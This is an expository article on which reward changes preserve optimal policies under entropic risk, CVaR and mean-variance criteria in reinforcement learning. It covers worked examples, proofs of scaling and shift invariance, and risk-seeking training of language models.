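# Which Reward Changes Preserve Optimal Policies under Entropic Risk, CVaR and Mean-Variance

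## Returns, policies and the criteria that rank them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions and receives a numerical reward after each one. A designer defines the task by writing a function that gives positive rewards for some events and negative rewards for others, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time.

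Designers often alter the reward function. They rescale rewards to keep an algorithm numerically stable, subtract a constant to centre the values on zero, or add bonuses for partial progress to speed up learning. Others infer the reward function from demonstrations or human preferences, and such data usually fit many functions equally well. In all these cases, it matters whether the different functions favour the same behaviour.

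If an agent maximises its average total reward, multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which behaviour is best. Neither does potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus computed from the change in some function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this method in 1999. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) sets out both facts and extends the second.

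Maximising the average return is not always the right goal. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give the example of an autonomous car that improves its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people often weigh risk as well as averages, although most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume that they do not. When the ranking accounts for risk, a reward change that preserves the optimal policy under the average may no longer do so.

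### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a discount factor γ and a horizon, which is the number of decisions and may be infinite. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes a probability distribution over start states and writes the reward as R(s, a, s′), where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Because the reward can depend on s′, a designer can give different rewards to two outcomes of the same action, which widens the range of possible reward changes.

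A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind looks only at the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A history-dependent policy can also use everything that has happened so far. In a discounted MDP with bounded rewards, under mild technical conditions, an agent that maximises expected return can do as well with the simplest kind as with any other policy, but some risk-sensitive agents do worse if they are limited to it.

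The return G is the discounted sum of the rewards along one trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now contributes about 0.35 to the return. The trajectory determines the return G, and a policy can produce many trajectories because transitions are random and the policy itself may randomise. G is therefore a random variable under any given policy.

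A criterion turns a policy's return distribution into one number, and the agent prefers the policy with the larger number. Two policies with the same return distribution therefore always tie. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this property law invariance and lists it among the basic properties in the study of risk measures.

### Four criteria

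**Expected return** is E[G], the average return over all trajectories. It does not depend on how spread out the returns are, so a certain return of 5 has the same value as an even chance of 10 or 0.

**The entropic risk measure**, or ERM, is

ERM(G) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)], with β > 0.

The exponential counts every possible return but gives low ones more weight than high ones, and the risk aversion β sets how much more. The logarithm and the factor −1/β convert the result back into units of reward. ERM approaches the expected return as β approaches zero and the worst possible return as β grows without limit, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes. In *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024) trace the criterion and the term "risk-sensitive" to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson.

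**Conditional value-at-risk**, or CVaR, at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. It ignores everything that happens in the better part of the distribution. A formula that works for any bounded return is

CVaR(G) = the largest value, over all numbers η, of η − (1/α) E[max(η − G, 0)].

Many texts instead describe CVaR as the average return given that the return falls at or below a cut-off. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz specify that this description is exact for continuous distributions, but it can fail when a few outcomes carry large probabilities. Their CVaR has the opposite sign because it measures a loss, and their β is the discount factor, not the risk aversion. Formulas from different papers need to be put into the same notation and sign convention before they can be compared.

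**Penalised mean-variance** is E[G] − λ Var[G], where λ > 0 is the penalty per unit of variance. The penalty counts unexpectedly good returns as much as unexpectedly bad ones. Other ways of combining mean and variance respond differently to reward changes.

For small β, a Taylor expansion gives ERM(G) ≈ E[G] − (β/2) Var[G], so ERM at β = 0.1 behaves roughly like penalised mean-variance at λ = 0.05. The approximation omits the skewness and higher moments of the returns, which also affect ERM.

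### A safe action and a risky one

In a simple example, an agent makes one decision. The safe action gives a reward of 4 for certain, while the risky action gives 10 or 0 with equal chance. The episode then ends, so the return is just that reward.

The safe action has value 4 under every criterion, because its return never varies. For the risky action the four calculations run as follows.

- The expected return is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
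- For ERM at β = 0.1, the average of exp(−0.1 × G) is (0.368 + 1)/2 = 0.684. Its logarithm is −0.380, and multiplying by −10 gives 3.80.
- For CVaR at α = 0.8, the worst 80% of the probability consists of the 50% that pays 0 and a further 30% that pays 10. The mean over that part is (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75.
- The variance is 25, since both outcomes lie 5 away from the mean. Penalised mean-variance at λ = 0.05 is therefore 5 − 0.05 × 25 = 3.75.

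| Criterion | Safe action | Risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 5 | Risky |
| ERM, β = 0.1 | 4 | 3.80 | Safe |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 4 | 3.75 | Safe |
| Penalised mean-variance, λ = 0.05 | 4 | 3.75 | Safe |

The CVaR line shows that the cut-off description can give the wrong value. The 80% cut-off is 10, and the average of all returns at or below 10 is 5, the plain mean. The formula with η reaches its maximum at η = 10 and gives the correct value, 3.75, because it counts only part of the probability at 10.

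The risky action becomes optimal under ERM when β falls below about 0.082, under CVaR when α rises above 5/6, and under penalised mean-variance when λ falls below 0.04. These thresholds are close to the example's parameter values, which makes the example useful for studying reward changes, because a modest shift in effective risk aversion reverses the choice.

### Static and nested criteria

The calculations above apply each criterion once, to the distribution of the whole return. That makes the criterion static. A nested criterion works backwards from the end, and at every step applies the same rule ρ to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

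v(s) = ρ( R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ), where the randomness lies in the next state s′.

Static and nested evaluation give the same expected return, since an average of averages is the overall average, but they can give different values for CVaR. Suppose an agent faces two independent, undiscounted steps, each giving a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and uses CVaR at α = 0.5. The total is 0 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/2 and 20 with probability 1/4. The worst half is an equal mixture of 0 and 10, so static CVaR is 5. Nested CVaR evaluates the last step first and gets 0, the mean of its worst half. Adding that 0 to the first step's reward and taking the worst half again gives 0 overall. The nested calculation uses only the bad outcome at both steps, while the worst half of the total includes many trajectories with only one bad step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based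 Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this compounding as a drawback of the nested approach, and Muni and colleagues add that the resulting policies are often too conservative and harder to interpret.

A nested criterion can assign different values to policies that have identical return distributions. *RA-PbRL* (2024), a paper on learning from preferences under risk, constructs a small MDP with two such policies. Static CVaR gives both of them 0.41, while nested CVaR gives one 0.33 and the other 0.36, because nested CVaR depends on when the uncertainty resolves as well as on the total return.

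Under the static version, a policy that ranks best at the start may no longer rank best partway through, when the agent applies the same criterion to what remains. Standard planning methods assume that every later part of an optimal policy is itself optimal. Buffet and colleagues note that this assumption generally fails under risk-sensitive criteria, but that in most cases it can be restored with an augmented state, which combines the environment's state with a record of the reward received so far. Unless otherwise qualified, ERM, CVaR and penalised mean-variance refer to the static versions.

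### What a reward change can preserve

A guarantee about a reward change can cover either the set of optimal policies or the whole ranking of policies. Preserving the ranking is the stronger guarantee, because it also preserves the optimal set. For example, if three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a change that makes them worth 5, 3 and 4 keeps the same action optimal but swaps the order of the other two.

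Far more reward changes preserve the optimal policies than preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and colleagues characterise every reward change that keeps the optimal policies of a given MDP under expected return. In effect, the designer may assign each state any new value, provided that every optimal action achieves exactly that value and every other action achieves less. The size of each shortfall is unrestricted, so the order of the suboptimal actions can change. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution. Successor redistribution changes rewards across possible next states while keeping their mean for each state and action.

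Skalse and colleagues argue for preserving the full ranking of policies because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum. If an algorithm finds the second-best policy under the altered rewards, a guarantee about the optimal set doesn't determine how that policy scores under the original rewards.

Guarantees also differ in the environments they cover. Suppose the reward function in the safe-or-risky example has an entry for a third result of the risky action, one that never occurs. Changing this entry from 0 to −1000 has no effect on any policy. But in an environment where the third result has probability 1% and the payments of 10 and 0 have 49.5% each, the same change lowers the risky action's expected return from 4.95 to −5.05, so the safe action becomes the better choice. This matters in practice whenever a designer tunes rewards in a simulator whose probabilities differ from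 those of the real system.

Scaling and potential-based shaping are attractive for expected return because the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues also study the case where the designer knows only that certain transitions are impossible. They call an added reward optimality-preserving if it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP consistent with that knowledge.

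### A test for scaling and shifting

Many reward changes have a simple effect on returns: they turn every return G into kG + c, with k positive and with the same k and c for every trajectory. Positive scaling gives k with c = 0. A constant shift, meaning the same number added to the return of every trajectory, gives k = 1 and some c. In this case most of the MDP drops out of the problem. A policy that had return G now has return kG + c, and the ranking survives if, for any two return distributions G₁ and G₂,

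ρ(kG₁ + c) ≥ ρ(kG₂ + c) exactly when ρ(G₁) ≥ ρ(G₂).

If ρ(kG + c) is always a strictly increasing function of ρ(G), the reward change preserves the criterion ρ's whole ranking of policies in every environment where it turns each return G into kG + c.

Replacing the return G with kG + c, where k > 0, preserves the ranking of policies by expected return because E[kG + c] = kE[G] + c. With k = 3 and c = −7, the risky action's expected return goes from 5 to 8 and the safe action's from 4 to 5, so the risky action still ranks higher. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) states as a lemma that a positive linear transformation of expected returns leaves every preference between trajectory distributions unchanged.

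If a reward change alters the order of the distributions of some pair of returns G₁ and G₂, it also changes the optimal action in a one-decision MDP where one action yields G₁ and the other yields G₂. So for the four criteria here, a change that fails the test can't be guaranteed to preserve optimal policies in every environment, though it may still preserve them in a particular one.

The test has one part for c and another for k. The usual requirement for c is translation invariance, ρ(G + c) = ρ(G) + c, which means that adding a constant to every return changes the value by the same amount. The corresponding requirement for k is ρ(kG) = kρ(G). A criterion can meet one requirement without meeting the other. Potential-based shaping reduces to a constant shift under certain conditions. The test generally does not cover successor redistribution, because redistribution raises some returns and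 lowers others.

### Constants added at every step

Adding a constant to every step's reward looks like the simplest constant shift of all, and sometimes it is. If the task never ends and each step gains an extra b, every return gains

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 10 to every return, whatever the agent does. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, every return also rises by the same amount, which is 10 for ten undiscounted steps.

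Adding a constant to every reward can change how policies rank when episodes vary in length. Without discounting, an extra 1 per step raises the return by the number of steps, which may depend on the agent's choices. Suppose one route takes 3 steps and has a return of 5, while another takes 6 steps and has a return of 4. After the change, the short route has a return of 8 and the long one 10, so the preference reverses even without randomness or risk aversion. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a starker example, a grid world in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If the designer raises the reward per step to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

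Discounting reduces the effect of episode length but does not remove it. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the discounted return of an N-step episode by (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.9 is 2.71 over 3 steps and 4.69 over 6. If the discounted returns were 5 for the 3-step route and 4 for the 6-step route, they become 7.71 and 8.69, so the longer route still ranks higher.

The end of an episode is often modelled as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, so that every trajectory is infinite. Adding a constant to each step's reward then shifts all returns equally only if the absorbing state's reward includes the constant too. In that case both routes gain exactly 10 at γ = 0.9, and the short route still has the higher return. If the absorbing state's reward remains 0, the gain still depends on the episode's length. Zero-reward absorbing states have a separate use when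 rewards are inferred from preference data. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot identify a constant added to every step, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests including absorbing transitions with zero reward as one way to remove the ambiguity.

Adding a constant to every step's reward creates a further problem for a risk-sensitive agent when episode length is random. Suppose two policies both return exactly 4, without discounting, but one always finishes in 3 steps and the other finishes in 1 or 5 with equal chance. Both score 4 under all four criteria. Adding 1 to every step's reward makes the return depend on episode length, so the fixed-length policy returns 7 for certain and the random-length policy returns 5 or 9. Both still have an expected return of 7. But for the random-length policy, ERM at β = 0.1 and penalised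 mean-variance at λ = 0.05 both give 6.80, and CVaR at α = 0.8 gives 6.50, so all three now rank the fixed-length policy higher.

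## Entropic risk: constant shifts are harmless, scaling changes the risk aversion

Suppose a reward change turns every return G into kG + c. Under the entropic risk measure, the constant c doesn't affect how policies rank. The factor k has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the agent's risk aversion β by k, so rescaling the rewards without changing β may change which policy is best.

### The two identities

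Write ERM_β for the entropic risk measure with risk aversion β. Adding c to every return multiplies every exponential by the same factor exp(−βc), and a constant factor can move outside the expectation:

ERM_β(G + c) = −(1/β) log( exp(−βc) E[exp(−βG)] )
= −(1/β) ( −βc + log E[exp(−βG)] )
= ERM_β(G) + c.

Every policy's value rises by c, so a constant shift leaves the ranking as it was for every β.

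For scaling, the trick is to group k with β instead of with G:

ERM_β(kG) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βkG)]
= k × ( −(1/(kβ)) log E[exp(−(kβ)G)] )
= k ERM_{kβ}(G).

*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) proves the identity ERM_β(kG) = k ERM_{kβ}(G) for k > 0 and calls it positive quasi-homogeneity. The k in front multiplies every policy's value and so leaves the ranking unchanged, but the k in the subscript changes the risk aversion, which can change the ranking. An agent with risk aversion β and rewards multiplied by k ranks policies exactly as an agent with risk aversion kβ does under the original rewards. Replacing β by β/k restores the original ranking, because ERM_{β/k}(kG) = k ERM_β(G).

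For small β, the entropic objective is approximately E[G] − (β/2) Var[G]. Scaling rewards by k multiplies the mean by k but the variance penalty by k², so the objective becomes k(E[G] − (kβ/2) Var[G]).

Scaling changes the risk aversion because β has units. The exponent βG must be a pure number, so if returns are in dollars, β is measured per dollar. Hau and colleagues point out that an agent using ERM may prefer X to Y when profits are in dollars and Y to X when the same profits are in cents. This happens in the safe-or-risky example at β = 0.05. In dollars, the risky action is worth 4.38 and the safe one 4. In cents, with β still at 0.05, the risky action is worth about 14 and the safe one 400.

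According to Hau and colleagues, such reversals are why practitioners rarely use ERM. But the ranking reverses only if the rewards are converted and β is not, and dividing β by 100 along with the change to cents restores the original ranking. In practice, choosing a sensible β requires knowing the size of the returns. Discounting raises a related problem for planning, because it scales later rewards down further at every step.

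The identity also limits what an observer can infer from behaviour. Rewards R with risk aversion β produce the same ranking of policies as rewards kR with risk aversion β/k. Someone estimating both the reward function and β from an agent's choices can therefore recover their product but not the scale of either one, unless other information fixes it.

### The safe and risky actions at different scales

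At β = 0.1, the agent in the one-decision example prefers the safe action, worth 4, to the risky one, worth 3.80.

Adding 3 to every reward raises the safe action's reward to 7 and the risky action's possible rewards to 13 and 3. Their values become 7 and 6.80, so the agent still chooses the safe action.

Halving every reward means the safe action gives 2 and the risky action gives 5 or 0. The average of exp(−0.1 × G) for the risky action is now (0.607 + 1)/2 = 0.803. Dividing its logarithm, −0.219, by −0.1 gives the risky action a value of 2.19, which is higher than the safe action's 2. In the original units these values are 4.38 and 4, the same values an agent with β = 0.05 would assign to the unscaled rewards.

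The table gives the risky action's value, converted back to the original units, for several scaling factors. The safe action is worth 4 in every row.

| Factor on all rewards | Effective β | Value of risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.88 | Risky |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.38 | Risky |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.80 | Safe |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.83 | Safe |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 | Safe |

The choice flips at a factor of about 0.82, which brings the effective β down to the threshold of about 0.082.

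### Which utility functions keep their rankings

ERM belongs to the family of expected-utility criteria. An expected-utility agent ranks policies by E[u(G)], where u is a strictly increasing utility function. The certainty equivalent of a random return is the certain return with the same expected utility. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) presents ERM as the certainty equivalent under an exponential utility function.

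Within this family, the behaviour of ERM is close to unavoidable:

- Only linear and exponential utilities keep their rankings under every constant shift.
- On positive returns, only power and logarithmic utilities keep their rankings under every positive scaling.
- Only linear utility, which ranks policies by expected return, does both.

Two utility functions rank all return distributions alike exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Once the utilities of a low return and a high return are fixed, the utility of any return in between depends only on the probability of the high return that makes the agent indifferent between the gamble and getting the in-between return for certain. Two agents with the same preferences have the same indifference probabilities, so their utility functions can differ only in the choice of those two fixed values.

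Now add c to every return. Ranking the new returns by u is the same as ranking the old ones by the function u(x + c). If the ranking survives for every c, this function must be equivalent to u, so there are numbers a(c) > 0 and b(c) such that

u(x + c) = a(c)u(x) + b(c) for all x.

A strictly increasing function has a derivative at some point, and this equation extends the derivative from that point to every other. Differentiating removes b(c) and leaves u′(x + c) = a(c)u′(x). The derivative u′(0) cannot be zero, because u′ would then be zero everywhere and u would be constant. Setting x = 0 therefore gives a(c) = u′(c)/u′(0). With f(x) = u′(x)/u′(0), the condition becomes

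f(x + c) = f(x)f(c).

The only solutions that can arise from a derivative are f(x) = exp(−βx) for a real constant β. Integrating gives linear utility when β = 0, the risk-averse utility −exp(−βx) when β > 0, and a risk-seeking exponential when β < 0.

Taking logarithms reduces the scaling problem to the shift problem just solved. Let x = exp(y) be a positive return and let w(y) = u(exp(y)). Multiplying x by k adds log k to y, so w must keep its rankings under every shift and must therefore be linear or exponential in y. A linear w gives u(x) = log x, and an exponential w gives a power of x, with a minus sign if the exponent is negative. Only the linear function is on both this list of utilities and the list for shifts.

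Scaling all rewards by a positive constant never changes the choices of an agent with logarithmic utility, but adding a constant can, which is the reverse of the ERM agent. Suppose such an agent chooses between a certain 4 and an even chance of 10 or 1. The gamble's certainty equivalent is √(10 × 1) = 3.16, so the agent takes the certain 4. Tripling all the rewards raises the gamble's certainty equivalent to 9.49 and the certain reward to 12, so the choice stays the same. Adding 10 to all the original rewards raises them to √(20 × 11) = 14.83 and 14, so the agent switches to the gamble.

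The restriction to positive returns matters only for the second result. If returns can be negative, scaling also preserves the rankings given by other utilities, such as one that counts each unit of loss twice as heavily as each unit of gain. A shift that turns losses into gains can still change the ranking under that utility, so linear utility remains the only one whose rankings stay the same under both shifts and scaling.

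### From wealth to Markov decision processes

Economists arrived at the same classes of utility by asking how attitudes to risk depend on wealth. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, considers an investor with wealth w who can either bear a small gamble ε with mean zero or give up a certain amount a. The investor is indifferent when E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − a). Expanding both sides for small gambles gives

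a ≈ ½ × ( −u″(w)/u′(w) ) × Var[ε].

In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, Pratt (1964) measures local risk aversion by the ratio −u″/u′. For the utility −exp(−βx), this ratio equals β at every level of wealth, so the investor pays the same premium to avoid a given gamble whether rich or poor. Shift invariance in reinforcement learning is the same property, with the constant c as initial wealth. For risks measured as a proportion of total assets, Pratt uses −xu″/u′, which is constant for power and logarithmic utilities.

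*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) applies constant risk aversion to sequential decisions, using value iteration for processes of finite length and policy iteration for infinite ones. It assumes the delta property, which means that raising every prize in a lottery by the same amount raises the certainty equivalent by that amount (*Paper Note: Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes*, 2024).

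For certainty equivalents, the delta property is equivalent to having a ranking that no constant shift changes. An agent is indifferent between G and the certain amount CE(G). If adding c to every return leaves its ranking unchanged, it is also indifferent between G + c and CE(G) + c, so CE(G + c) = CE(G) + c, which is the delta property.

We can derive expected utility instead of assuming it by using a theorem on means that Nagumo and Kolmogorov proved in 1930 and de Finetti extended in 1931. Suppose a rule assigns a "mean" to every distribution, is continuous and strictly increasing, and gives a constant its own value. Suppose also that replacing part of a distribution with that part's mean never changes the overall mean. Then the rule must be the certainty equivalent of some utility function. If the rule also has the delta property, it must be either the expected return or ERM, including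 ERM's risk-seeking version. CVaR fails the replacement condition, so the theorem does not rule out that CVaR preserves rankings under both shifts and scaling.

### Normalising rewards while β stays fixed

Many reinforcement learning programs divide rewards by σ, a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards or returns. This is positive scaling with k = 1/σ, which doesn't change the optimal policies under expected return. But an agent that uses ERM with a fixed β has an effective risk aversion of β/σ in the original reward units, so its objective changes whenever σ changes during training.

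Suppose the program sets β = 0.5 and the estimate is σ = 5. The effective β is then 0.1, and the safe action is better. If the agent later reaches a part of the environment with larger rewards and the estimate rises to 10, the effective β drops to 0.05 and the risky action becomes better, although the payments from both actions have not changed.

The agent's own choices can also cause the drift. In the one-decision example with β = 0.4, suppose σ is computed from the returns of the current policy. An agent that always takes the risky action has σ = 5 and an effective β of 0.08, just low enough for the risky action to stay optimal. An agent that picks each action half the time has σ = 3.57 and an effective β of 0.112, so training moves it towards the safe action. That reduces σ, which raises the effective β further. Two training runs with identical settings can therefore end with opposite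 policies if they start from different ones. Averaging the estimate of σ over many states or a long history would weaken this loop, because the estimate would respond more slowly.

By the scaling identity, the program can hold the risk aversion at β₀ in original units by setting β = β₀σ each time it updates σ, or by computing the exponential from the unscaled rewards. The program also needs to keep σ constant within each episode. Otherwise, early and late rewards are divided by different values, and the new return is no longer a fixed multiple of the original.

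Some algorithms avoid the problem by adjusting the risk parameter automatically. Nass and colleagues compare their risk-sensitive policy gradient with relative entropy policy search, or REPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy. REPS fixes a bound ε on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and then chooses a temperature η to minimise

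ηε + η log E[exp(R/η)],

where R is the return. The quantity 1/η acts as a risk-seeking β. Multiplying every return by k multiplies the best η by k as well, so R/η and the resulting policy update stay the same. As Nass and colleagues note, REPS re-optimises the temperature at every iteration, while the user of a plain ERM gradient must schedule the risk factor by hand. Entropic value-at-risk gains scale invariance in a similar way, by optimising over β instead of fixing it.

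Constant shifts don't change the ranking of policies, but they still need some care in training. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) drops the logarithm and optimises the expected exponential directly, which has the same optimal policies. Adding c to every return then multiplies the gradient by exp(−βc), so at β = 0.1, adding 100 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 22,000. Optimisers that rescale their own steps, such as Adam, which the paper uses, can offset much of this. Dividing by the average exponential, as the gradient of the full ERM does, removes the factor entirely.

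### Comparing β across experiments

β depends on the units of reward, so comparing its values across experiments means little unless the rewards are on the same scale. β multiplied by the range of possible returns has no units, so it can be used for a rough comparison.

In a simulated investment problem, Nass and colleagues trained policies with risk aversions of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 to divide capital among 30 assets, where assets with higher average returns also carried more risk. Higher risk aversion produced narrower return distributions with lower means, while policies trained at low values optimized almost only for expected return. Scaling the returns has the same effect as changing the risk aversion, so the policy that is optimal at 10 would also be optimal at 1 if every asset's return were ten times as large.

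Noorani and colleagues tested much smaller values on Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, training with one pole length and testing with others. For a policy gradient method they used a β of magnitude 0.1, both risk-averse and risk-seeking, and for an actor-critic method they tried magnitudes up to 0.01. The risk-averse setting gave the steadiest performance across pole lengths, and they concluded that choosing a risk-averse sign was roughly enough as long as β stayed close to zero. But what counts as close to zero depends on the size of the rewards. In the standard version of Cart-Pole each step gives a reward of 1, so with their discount factor of 0.99 a return can approach 100. At β = 0.1, the product of β and such a return is close to 10, which is far from risk-neutral.

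These experiments vary β at one reward scale. They don't need to test other scales to find the optimal policy, because multiplying rewards by k has the same effect on it as multiplying β by k. Learning can still differ between the two, because scaling the rewards also multiplies the gradient by k. The runs match exactly only if the learning rate for the scaled rewards is divided by k.

### Language models trained with exponential utility

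*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the risk-seeking version of ERM to language models trained on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Standard training often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but reduces the variety of its answers, so many attempts together solve fewer problems than they could. The paper's objective for each prompt is (1/β) log E[exp(βr)], where r is the reward and a positive β means risk-seeking. As β grows, the objective moves from the average reward towards the maximum.

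Their algorithm modifies GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group average. In place of the reward minus the average, each answer receives the weight

(1/β) × ( exp(βr) / (average of exp(βr) over the group) − 1 ).

A constant added to every reward cancels in the fraction. Multiplying the rewards by k gives k times the weight that the original rewards would have with risk parameter kβ, so the scaling identity also holds for individual training updates.

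Jiang and colleagues first illustrated the method with a choice among 100 actions. The initial policy was concentrated near an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action had a reward of 1. Policies trained with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, but those trained with β of 4 or more reached the best action. If the rewards were halved, getting the same result would require a β of at least 8 and twice the learning rate.

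They compared β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on two mathematics models and judged 2 the best compromise between accuracy on one attempt and success over many. In their main results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the DeepMath-103K problems, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 26.6% to 28.6% for one attempt and from 45.3% to 48.3% for at least one success in 32 attempts. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the one-attempt score stayed almost level, at 21.3% against 21.4%, while the 32-attempt score rose from 37.5% to 42.0%.

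Suppose an experiment uses β = 2 and rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. Scoring answers +1 and −1 instead doubles the rewards and then subtracts 1. Subtracting 1 doesn't change the optimal policy, but doubling the rewards is equivalent to using β = 4 with the original scores. Anyone who copies a published β therefore needs to check how that experiment scored its answers.

For a single prompt with only two possible rewards, β cannot change which policy is best, because the objective increases with the chance of a correct answer at every β. It can change the best policy when there are trade-offs between prompts. Suppose policy A always solves one problem and never solves another, while policy B solves each 45% of the time. A has the higher average reward, 0.50 against 0.45. But B is better under the risk-seeking objective at β = 2, scoring 0.68 against 0.50 when averaged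 over the two problems. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 0.1 and keeps β = 2, the effective β falls to 0.2. B then scores 0.47 in the original units, so A is better again.

Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, derive the weighting between prompts exactly. If a fraction p of a group's answers is correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the risk-sensitive weight equals the ordinary GRPO weight multiplied by

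(e^β − 1) / ( β(1 − p + pe^β) ).

At β = 2, this multiplier is 2.28 when 1 of 16 answers is correct and 0.46 when 15 of 16 are, so training emphasizes hard problems more.

The formula has a consequence for normalisation. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Both Jiang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues leave this step out, and Jiang and colleagues cite the bias it introduces as their reason. Under exponential utility there is a further reason, which depends on where the division takes place:

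- Dividing the rewards before taking exponentials gives each prompt a different effective β. With β = 2, it is 4 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 8.3 for one that it solves once in 16 attempts.
- Dividing the final weights by their own standard deviation cancels the multiplier. With 0-or-1 rewards, β then has no effect at all.

Yu and colleagues train diffusion language models, which start from masked text and reveal it in stages, and they deliberately lower β within each answer as more of the text becomes visible. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, β falls from 1.0 towards 0.5. This model scored 9.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with one attempt per problem, against 3.9% with ordinary GRPO. The comparison is less reliable than the gap suggests, because the researchers chose both the β schedule and the training checkpoints after looking at evaluation results,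 and they repeated their measurements by resampling from the same trained model without repeating the training. They also warn that their clipped training update may not correspond exactly to an entropic objective.

One of their controls does help separate the effect of risk sensitivity from that of update size. On a 4-billion-parameter model, they rescaled the risk-sensitive weights to the same overall magnitude as those of ordinary GRPO, and the gains persisted, so larger steps alone do not explain the improvement. This rescaling leaves β unchanged because it comes after the exponential, whereas rescaling the rewards themselves would change the effective β.

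## CVaR and other coherent measures: shifts and positive scaling are both harmless

If a reward change turns every return G into kG + c, for constants k > 0 and c, then every policy's CVaR becomes k times its old value plus c, so the ranking of policies stays the same at every level α. The same is true of all coherent measures.

### The axioms of coherence

Banks and insurers also summarise an uncertain outcome in one number, and Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that such a number should have. In terms of returns, where larger is better, a measure ρ is coherent if it is:

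- monotone: if G₁ is at least as large as G₂ in every outcome, then ρ(G₁) ≥ ρ(G₂);
- translation invariant: ρ(G + c) = ρ(G) + c for every constant c;
- positively homogeneous: ρ(kG) = kρ(G) for every k ≥ 0;
- superadditive: ρ(G₁ + G₂) ≥ ρ(G₁) + ρ(G₂).

Superadditivity means that the value of two uncertain returns combined is at least the sum of their separate values. Papers that measure costs reverse this inequality. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) uses convexity instead of the inequality, and the two are equivalent for a positively homogeneous measure.

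Translation invariance and positive homogeneity give ρ(kG + c) = kρ(G) + c, which passes the test for scaling and shifting. The other two axioms aren't needed. ERM is monotone and translation invariant, but neither positively homogeneous nor superadditive. At β = 0.1, the risky action is worth 3.80, so two copies valued separately are worth 7.60, but a single gamble that pays double, 20 or 0, is worth only 5.66.

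### A proof from the formula with η

The proof starts from the earlier formula for CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced:

CVaR(G) = sup over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − G)₊] },

where x₊ means max(x, 0). To apply it to kG + c, substitute kη + c for η. Because k is positive, kη + c takes every real value as η does, so the substitution doesn't affect the supremum:

CVaR(kG + c) = sup over η of { kη + c − (1/α) E[(kη + c − kG − c)₊] }
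= sup over η of { kη + c − (k/α) E[(η − G)₊] }
= k CVaR(G) + c.

The constant c cancels inside the brackets, and k can move outside them because (kx)₊ = kx₊ when k is positive. A negative k would turn the best returns into the worst ones, and the proof would fail.

The proof doesn't require a continuous distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, stress that CVaR is coherent for general distributions too, which matters because many applications use a finite set of scenarios or samples.

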